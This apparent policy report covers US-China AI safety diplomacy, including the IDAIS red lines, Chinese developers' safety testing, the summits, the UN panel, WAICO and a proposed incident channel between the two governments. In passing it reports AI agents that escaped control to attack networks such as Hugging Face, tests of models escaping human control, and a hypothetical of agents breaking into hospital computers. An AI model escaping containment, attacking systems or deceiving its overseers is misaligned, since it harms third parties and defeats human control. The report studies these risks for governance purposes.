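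The English terms have changed too. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. When the American institute dropped "safety" from its name that June and became CAISI, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI now tests Chinese models for political bias as well as security flaws. In September 2025 it found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested, though a Chinese regulator might treat some of those answers as evidence that the model was safe.

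Negotiators can avoid much of this confusion by describing events instead of using the word "safety". For example, "a model gives a user working instructions for making a nerve agent" means the same in both languages.

### The red lines that scientists signed

Leading Chinese and Western researchers meet and agree on joint statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

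The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on five red lines:

- Replication or improvement: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
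- Power seeking: no system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyber attacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

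Four of the lines concern what a system *can* do, whether or not it ever does it. That makes them strict, and current models may already have crossed one of them, because the OpenAI models that took over AISI's Zero Energy network could probably cause serious losses at a poorly guarded company. The lines also use terms such as "substantially" and "unduly" without defining them.

In Venice in September 2024, the group discussed how countries might enforce such limits, and called for emergency preparedness agreements and independent research on verification. A statement from Shanghai in July 2025 called on governments to set red lines that consider what a system tends to do as well as what it can do. Such red lines would be easier for developers to meet but harder to check, because it is easier to show that a model can break into a network than that it never will.

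Many of the same people have also published together. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned of an "irreversible loss of human control". Their co-authors included Yao and Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua.

No government has adopted the five lines, and the signatories don't speak for their governments, though some of the Chinese signatories are close to theirs. Yao, Xue and Zeng Yi, another Chinese scientist who warns of human extinction, help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025 and calls itself China's counterpart to bodies such as AISI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). MIRI, an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, sees their views as a sign that Beijing is willing to cooperate. But Geopolitechs found in September 2025 that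 much of China's academic debate had little influence on policy. A year later, TC260's preface mentioned recursive self-improvement, which the scientists had warned about in Beijing. They may have influenced the preface, or Chinese officials may just have been responding to widely read American news.

### Do developers test for the risks their governments name?

Outsiders cannot tell what safety testing most Chinese models have had. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026, in which only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a published safety report from the developer. The figure includes years when such reports were rare everywhere, and it gives a minor model the same weight as a famous one. Chinese developers must also send the regulator a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, so a model without a published report may still have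 been tested. But the compulsory tests focus on content, and foreign governments cannot read the assessments.

Chinese companies had promised more. Seventeen of them signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, which included testing their models and being more open about safety. For a long time there was little sign of this in public. In the autumn of 2026 several leading developers began to publish or do more, according to Thorbecke:

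| Developer | Model | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Hy4 | Published an 81-page report with independent tests of frontier risks |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Commissioned an outside test of whether the model could escape human control |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reduced the model's cyber abilities |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.3 | Reviewed security, then released the weights in stages |
| Alibaba | Latest flagship | Added safeguards and kept the most powerful version closed |

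These steps differ in value. Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to publish independent tests of this kind, but OpenAI had included outside testing in its GPT-4 report more than three years earlier, in March 2023. Despite Z.ai's caution, GLM 5.3 was the model behind the Firefox attacks that Epoch AI reported. Moonshot's approach is the most interesting for an open-weight model because users can strip out a refusal fairly easily, whereas training a missing ability back in takes more skill and money.

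Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of China's internet regulator, acknowledged some of the gaps in September 2026, saying that China still lacked regular professional testing of safety guardrails, contaminated training data and hidden back doors in open-source components. 央广网, the website of China National Radio, reported his remarks in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Chinese scientists are doing some of this testing themselves. A Shanghai laboratory with links to Fudan University examined five leading open-weight models and found that the basic ingredients of loss of control were already present and measurable, according to Thorbecke.

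Western developers publish more, but unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic usually release a long report with each major model, covering weapons, hacking and the model's tendency to deceive. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report several weeks later. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 that July without one. In the same month the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, graded seven developers on safety. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and both Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), got an F. Developers got credit for publishing, which favours American companies, and the grades predate the recent Chinese steps.

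Law explains part of the difference. The EU's code requires signatories to document their tests, and a California law in force since January 2026 makes the largest frontier developers publish their safety plans. The federal government has no equivalent, and the president has tried to weaken state laws of this kind. In official documents, the Chinese government says more about loss of control than the American government does, but American companies have published far more evidence about it.

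Publishing a report also does not make a company safe. OpenAI is among the developers that disclose the most, yet it did not notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. If a Chinese developer had a similar accident and published nothing, Chinese officials would have to decide whether to tell anyone abroad.

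## What have the summits and the United Nations achieved since 2023?

No global agreement obliges a government to warn others of a serious AI accident, even after four summits and a first round of UN talks. The meetings have produced joint statements, a few bodies that study or test AI, and some changes in how companies behave. But the United States and China rarely work together in those bodies, and the statements have become vaguer as more countries have signed them.

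### Bletchley Park and the decision to invite China

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited China to the first summit despite objections from his own party. He argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (UK government, 2023) that there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. According to HuffPost UK, his foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said the government could not keep the British public safe from AI if it excluded one of the leading nations in the field.

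Britain's invitation to China came at an awkward moment. News had broken in September 2023 that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. (He denied it, and prosecutors dropped the case two years later.) Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". The Independent reported that Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, thought "no reasonable person" would expect China to keep to anything such a summit agreed. Her objection would be serious against a treaty, but the summit produced almost no commitments that a government could break.

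China sent a vice-minister of science and technology to the 2023 AI Safety Summit and signed the declaration along with 27 other countries and the EU. New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They also agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and that countries could best address them by cooperating. It was the first warning of this kind that both the United States and China had signed.

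The promises that followed were much weaker. Governments promised to identify shared risks, study them together and make their own policies, which could differ according to "national circumstances". They created no regulator or inspectorate, set no limit on what companies could build, and accepted no duty to report accidents.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists further measures that some participants wanted but the meeting put off to later ones. These included requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it, having governments test models early in training as well as just before release, and requiring an "infallible off-switch" for AI used in critical infrastructure. No later summit has made any of these an obligation.

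China also took no part in the most practical agreement, reached on the second day. Ten countries, the EU and the leading Western AI companies backed a plan for governments to test new models before and after release. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments would work on this with others that had "aligned interests". Britain had therefore included China in discussions of AI's dangers but not in the testing, and that division has lasted ever since.

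### From Seoul to New Delhi

Britain, the United States and China all signed the main statement at only two of the four summits.

| Summit | Countries signing | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | No | No | Yes |
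| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 at first | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In Seoul, the ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing plan adopted a leaders' declaration. The next day, a larger group of ministers promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, meaning the points at which a model's abilities would be too dangerous without extra safeguards. Chinese officials took part in the ministers' meeting, but China did not sign. The ministers wanted proposals ready for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds.

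The companies' promises in Seoul were more specific. Sixteen developers, including China's Z.ai, made a voluntary commitment to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. Each company would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how it would keep its models below them. If it could not keep a model below them, it would not develop or release it. Four more companies joined later, two of them Chinese. By March 2025 METR had counted 12 published frameworks, none from a Chinese company.

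The Paris summit was held on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after President Trump returned to office. Its hosts, France and India, had dropped "safety" from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reported that China signed the declaration but Britain and the United States did not. The declaration covered open, inclusive and ethical AI, narrowing the digital divide, and AI's energy use.

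The United States and Britain gave different reasons for refusing to sign. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship". The Americans had also reportedly objected to the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI", according to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*. Britain had almost the opposite complaint, that the text was too vague on global governance and too light on national security.

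Not everyone believed this. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the Paris text the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal partly because it would help British companies work with American partners. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Britain had a real argument, since the Paris text had much less on catastrophic risk than the one it negotiated at Bletchley. But it signed an equally undemanding text a year later, once the Americans were willing to sign too, which makes the denial harder to believe.

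The signatories in New Delhi called secure and trustworthy AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories, and found no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity. ThePrint (2026) lists Britain, the United States, China and Russia among the signatories. Three more countries joined soon afterwards.

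The United States endorsed the declaration without changing its policy. The day before, Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, had told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." His government could still endorse the declaration because it placed no obligations on the United States. Governments promised little at either Bletchley or New Delhi. They wrote about catastrophe at Bletchley and mostly about the benefits of AI in New Delhi, where three times as many countries signed.

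### A testing network without China

The Seoul summit's most lasting result was a statement of intent on safety science, which led to a network of government testing institutes, according to the Australian government. The network began work in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to the network's "long-term priorities" and the pace of AI development. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes that year,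 so the change was probably also political.

The network has run three joint tests. The United States helped lead the first, a pilot in November 2024. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, as the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) explains, and the third was about AI agents. The United States is the only member missing from the published lists of participants for the second and third tests.

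*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the third test worked. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking. In Singapore's part, the testers gave two models, acting as agents, about 160 tasks in English and then in eight other languages. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as posting messages from a file when one of them included a password. The agents used imitation tools, so no mistake could cause real damage. Two other models then judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and people checked those judgments.

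The main purpose was to learn how to test agents, and the participants gave less weight to how the models scored. This may sound modest, but a government can't rely on another country's result unless it trusts the method. Small choices can change the outcome, such as whether an agent that refuses an innocent task has passed or failed. (In this exercise it failed.)

Members have since agreed on the general principles that testers should decide what they want to find out before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat the test, and state how uncertain the results are. They still disagree about how much to publish, because a detailed account of how to draw a dangerous ability out of a model could also help an attacker, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In July 2026 the network completed its first guide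 to best practice, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduced after a meeting in Seoul.

China had no obvious body to send when the network began. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, started work three months later, but the members have not brought it in. They have some reason for caution, since a method for measuring how well a model hacks is also useful to a country that wants to hack. But governments promised at Bletchley to support an "internationally inclusive" network of safety research, and this network leaves out China, one of the two countries that build most frontier models.

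The practical loss is smaller for models that are already public, because anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it, as America's CAISI did with DeepSeek's. Seah and colleagues also included Mandarin among their languages. But the members have no agreed way to compare methods with Chinese testers, and they don't learn what those testers find in unreleased models.

### The International AI Safety Report

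China takes part in the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley. They wanted a common account of what AI can do and how dangerous it is, somewhat like the UN climate panel's reports. Britain's science department asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it.

Bengio chairs a group of independent researchers who review the published evidence and write the text. Governments and international organisations nominate the members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. On the climate panel, by contrast, government delegates approve the summary line by line. Without that step, the AI report is faster to produce and harder for any one country to weaken, but a government can also ignore the conclusions more easily because it never agreed to them. The report describes the evidence and possible safeguards without recommending particular policies.

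The International AI Safety Report came out in an interim edition before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and in full editions before the Paris and New Delhi summits. Two shorter updates also came out in late 2025, because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report.

Chinese scientists have helped from the beginning. Zeng Yi represented China on the advisory panel for the first full edition, and Andrew Yao was a senior adviser. China was among the governments that backed the second edition, published in February 2026. The United States backed only the first. Backing the report commits a government to very little, but it gives Chinese officials who worry about loss of control over AI another document to cite.

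### The UN's panel and dialogue

The summits included only the countries their hosts invited. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies that every country would have access to: a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assembles the evidence, and the dialogue gives all 193 member states a chance to discuss it (Fudan University, 2026). Neither deals with military AI, and the panel may not tell governments what to do.

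The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, according to the United Nations (2026). No country can have more than two members, and the United States and China have two each. All members serve in a personal capacity, independently of governments and companies, as the United Nations stressed when the panel published its preliminary report.

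The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. China and many of America's allies voted in favour. Britain and its European partners can therefore work with China at the UN on something the United States rejects, but they can do little there about American companies.

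The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Organisations and individuals had sent more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. The programme covered AI's opportunities, unequal access to it, safety and human rights. According to IISD (2026), a research institute that follows UN meetings, the panel presented its preliminary report, which warned that present safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

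The UN's breadth is also a weakness, because countries that want help buying computers have to share a two-day agenda with countries that want to prevent a runaway AI system. The UN is better suited to helping most countries learn about the risks than to helping the few that build frontier models agree on limits. Those few could reach an agreement on their own, but other countries would have little reason to think it protected them.

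### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Ten days after the Geneva meeting began, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in the city. In *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the UN Charter and will promote "beneficial, safe and fair" AI.

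The founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also names Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University. By November there were 38 founding members, but the United States, Britain and the other G7 countries were not among them.

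WAICO appeals to many of its members for practical reasons. President Xi presented it as an answer to the needs of the Global South, a loose term for developing countries. According to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), China says its priorities include helping these countries build their own AI capabilities. A government that cannot afford its own data centre may care more about such help than about recursive self-improvement.

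The United States' general hostility to global AI bodies is enough to explain why it stayed out. Its allies probably had more specific reasons. Joining alongside Russia would mean accepting a Chinese-led organisation as a main forum for AI, and they already have the testing network and the UN. But if they stay out, the members will write the organisation's early rules and programmes without them.

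WAICO has defenders outside China. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. He called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China supports both the UN and WAICO, so the two are not simply competitors. The sharper contest is between China and the United States over who will help developing countries adopt AI.

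Some American commentators see it that way. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents a 2 September statement by G20 innovation ministers as the start of an American answer to WAICO. But China's representatives also agreed to the statement, so it is hard to read as a move against Beijing. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) is right that the two countries are broadly moving apart, though it was published a month before their governments announced a bilateral dialogue.

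WAICO is not yet fully operating, so it is too early to judge what it will do. China was the first member to approve the founding agreement. Its legislature did so on 6 November 2026, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. If WAICO concentrates on training officials and supplying computing power, it may help its members a lot without reducing catastrophic risk much. It could also help with safety, for instance by teaching members to test the open-weight models they download.

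### Words, institutions and conduct

The clearest results are in what governments have said. In November 2023 the American and Chinese governments accepted in writing that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and neither has withdrawn its signature. Later negotiators can quote the text, but it has not stopped the United States from opposing almost every attempt to build on it, and no country faces a penalty for ignoring it.

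The institutions are more substantial, but none of them brings American and Chinese government testers together. The United States belongs to the testing network, but China does not. China belongs to WAICO and supports the UN panel, which the United States voted against. Scientists from both countries sit on the UN panel, but only as individuals. These bodies can produce evidence and train people, but none has an American official whose job is to receive an alarming test result from a Chinese counterpart.

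Companies have changed their conduct the most. Several let AISI test their models before release, as they had agreed to do at Bletchley, though they remain free to refuse. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published safety frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the deadline for the promise made at Seoul, and it is hard to explain that timing without the summit. Anthropic, however, had published its first framework in September 2023, before any of the summits.

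Governments have changed less. Britain and other governments set up and funded testing institutes, which they might not have done without the Bletchley summit. But no government is known to have stopped or delayed a frontier model because of a summit or UN agreement.

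## What have the United States and China agreed, and how would their incident channel work?

The United States and China have agreed in writing to talk about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. In September 2026, each government mentioned the channel in a single sentence of its account of the presidents' summit. Neither has explained what counts as an incident, who would respond to a warning or what the recipient would have to do. As of 6 December, neither government was known to have opened the channel.

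### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to them six months earlier. The Americans raised what they saw as China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The delegations issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

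In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded the agreement. It required no change from the United States, which had held this policy since 2022, and neither side can check what the other does. It also doesn't cover AI that reads radar data or recommends targets, where a mistake could mislead the person making the decision. Still, it sets a limit on what AI may do, and the two governments have published nothing as specific since.

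President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was the first by an American president in nine years. The two sides discussed an official AI dialogue there but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai still credited the visit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework". Specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*, published by a Stanford University project, were less sure what the new channels for dialogue would achieve.

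The two governments' accounts of the visit differed, which is a reason to read both sides' accounts of a summit. The White House announced that the presidents had confirmed a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* points out that Chinese statements did not affirm this.

### Two accounts of the September summit

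*US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that in early September three American agencies formally accused six Chinese firms of copying American models, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed, and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

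Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry told reporters that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI as part of that round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under the trade arrangement, but the two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva.

Placing AI within the trade talks helps because Bessent and He meet often and have their presidents' confidence, whereas the diplomats and security officials who went to Geneva met once. But it also ties the AI talks to a trade truce that is due to expire in January 2027 (Sedensky, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*). If the truce collapses, the AI talks could stop too. China has already suspended talks over an unrelated dispute once, when it halted climate talks with Washington in August 2022 because House Speaker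 Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan.

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account late on the last evening of the visit, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
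| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two accounts match almost word for word except in what they call the technology, which suggests that officials negotiated the text together. The White House said both presidents had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Chinese government wrote "AI" throughout, as did the state news agency Xinhua in *Urgent* (2026). The two sides probably mean the same technology, but officials who run the channel will need a shared list of the systems it covers, because a duty officer may take "super intelligence" to mean only the most powerful models.

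China's Foreign Ministry also announced that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). This military arrangement would be separate from the AI channel, although either might cover an accident with an AI-guided drone.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, soon wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The agreed dialogue can still go ahead, because exchanging views and sending warnings do not require a global regulator. But his statement makes it less likely that this administration will let the dialogue grow into an agreement on limits.

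### What the November meetings added

Bessent described the American plans more fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Either country could use the channel to alert the other promptly to a serious incident involving its own models, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

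Bessent also said that Washington expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Some news reports presented this expectation as settled, but China's public summary of the dialogue mentioned neither subject, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted. The exchange would be a valuable addition if China agreed, because China is outside the international testing network.

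Bessent did not promise to slow AI down. Trump had told CBS a few days earlier, "I don't mind guardrails", but he did not want rules that would leave the United States "in a deep second position" behind China, according to The Yeshiva World's *“NO ILLUSIONS”* (2026). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, who spoke at the same dinner as Bessent, said that cooperation might not solve every challenge but that "none can be resolved without it".

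The presidents then met in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that rules could hold back innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", as Thorbecke reported, but gave no details. Trump's two statements are compatible if he meant guardrails that the two governments set between themselves. His position still differs greatly from Xi's, because China wants the UN and its own new organisation to have a role.

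After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent reported a potentially more important agreement between the leaders, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks, and Beijing has not confirmed it, so there is only one side's account. If real, the agreement would go well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024. But "involved" could mean that an officer approves every target, or only that an officer switched the system on.

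| Subject | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | In both governments' accounts, November 2024 |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | In both governments' accounts, September 2026 |
| Memorandum on military crisis communications | Announced by China, to be signed later |
| Exchange of testing methods | Expected by the United States |
| Humans involved in all military decisions made with AI | Reported by Bessent alone |
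| "Joint guardrails" | Reported by Trump alone, without details |

It is unclear whether the round of talks due in November took place. EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no date for it by 17 November. There is no known public account of a separate meeting. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so Washington may count the presidents' conversation there as the promised talks. If so, the governments kept to their timetable, but the presidents are unlikely to have worked out at a summit what a warning message should contain. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 in Miami this month.

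### How a warning would travel

Neither government has described how the channel would work, but any such channel needs six steps. Suppose an American company is testing a group of AI agents, and the agents get out onto the internet and begin breaking into hospital computers in Chengdu.

Somebody first has to detect the problem, and it may not be the developer. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only from Hugging Face. The company responsible then has to tell its government. California requires the largest developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, but those reports go to the state, not the federal government. Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. Beijing could therefore know that its hospitals are under attack before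 Washington knows that an American company is responsible, so the channel has to carry questions as well as warnings.

The American government next decides whether to notify China. It will want to know more before it admits anything, but the agents will remain in the hospitals' computers while it investigates. If they are exploiting an unknown flaw in common software, describing the flaw would help Chinese hospitals block them, but it would also help Chinese military hackers use the flaw elsewhere. Officials who face these questions for the first time during an emergency will probably wait too long, so the two sides would do better to agree on a threshold for notification beforehand. They could, for example, promise to report any AI system that is attacking computers in the other country and that its operator cannot stop.

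The message should be in writing and follow a fixed form, because a hurried interpreter can easily get a technical term wrong. It would set out when the incident began, which systems it has affected, whether the agents are still active and how to recognise them, for example by the internet addresses they use. The most important line might be a plain statement that nobody ordered the attack. The message should separate what the sender knows from what it suspects, so that a later correction does not look like a lie.

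The Chinese officials who receive the message then have to authenticate it, which means confirming that it came from the American government. A phone call is poor proof now that AI can imitate a minister's voice. The two sides could exchange secret codes in advance and send test messages every day to find faults before a crisis. An authenticated message could still be false, because a government that had attacked on purpose could use the same line to claim the attack was an accident. Beijing would therefore compare the warning with the records on the hospitals' computers.

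A reply has two parts, an acknowledgement and a full answer, and mixing them up causes delay. The duty officer can acknowledge the message within minutes if the rules don't require permission from above. The full answer may take hours because political leaders will want to approve it. An immediate acknowledgement matters because a sender who hears nothing cannot tell whether the other side is checking the facts or preparing to retaliate.

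In the follow-up, the American side would report when the company had shut the agents down, and the Chinese side would report whether the attacks had stopped. Weeks later, the two sides could exchange written explanations of the cause. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Follow-up reports on small incidents would be a good way to do this and would give staff practice before a large one.

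### What the two governments have not made public

The main gaps concern the decision to warn and what happens afterwards:

- Threshold: neither side has defined an "incident". Bessent spoke of "serious" ones, and the original American proposal covered threats to national security, which might exclude a failure that harmed only a few companies.
- Staffing: nobody outside the two governments knows which department would run the channel, or whether anyone would be on duty at three in the morning.
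- Duties after an alert: the recipient may have to acknowledge it, investigate or help, or may have no obligation at all.

Some of this may exist in private, and there are good reasons to keep technical details such as codes secret. There is less reason to hide the threshold, because companies need to know what to report to their governments, and a published threshold would make it harder for either side to pretend that an incident fell below it.

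According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that the channel, "if implemented", could become the first US-China arrangement specifically for AI crises, and that it needs no strategic trust because it rests on shared vulnerability. But neither government has announced the features he recommends, such as named contacts and a system for classifying incidents.

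### Is it like the Moscow hotline?

Berkowitz noted that some commentators liken the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963, Washington and Moscow signed a memorandum to set up a direct line. An annex specified a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a back-up radio link through Tangier, and the equipment at each end. Operators sent test messages every hour.

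The line opened on 30 August 1963, ten weeks after the signing. About as much time has now passed since the Washington summit, and neither government has published anything comparable to that annex. This may be because the hard part in 2026 is deciding what to send. The channel itself is technically easy to build, unlike the 1963 cable.

During the Six-Day War in June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, apparently by mistake. When American planes took off towards the ship, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders could otherwise have concluded that the United States was joining the war. A message that American AI agents had escaped from a test, and that nobody had ordered them to attack a Chinese hospital, would serve the same purpose.

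The comparison has other weaknesses. Governments own the nuclear missiles, but private companies own the AI models, and Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was the missing element. The early signs of an AI accident can also look just like ordinary crime or espionage, while a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. Finally, a hotline between leaders is meant for rare emergencies, whereas AI incidents might be frequent enough to need a permanent office with technical staff.

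A second Cold War agreement is a closer model. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war. They had been able to send such warnings by hotline since 1963, and the 1971 agreement required them to do so. The September 2026 texts provide for a means of sending warnings but do not require either country to use it.

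### When Beijing did not take the call

The American and Chinese presidents have had a direct telephone link since 1998, and the two countries' defence ministries have had one since 2008. But Chinese leaders have repeatedly declined to use such links when American officials most wanted to talk.

| Date | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Clinton for a week |
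| April 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan | American diplomats could not reach Chinese officials for hours |
| August 2022 | Pelosi visited Taiwan | China cancelled several sets of military talks |
| February 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart |

Chinese officials may leave a crisis call unanswered partly because they are reluctant to speak before the leadership has decided on a position, which can take days. Refusing a call is also a way to show anger. Some Chinese strategists also object that crisis lines encourage the United States to take risks near China's coast, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed.

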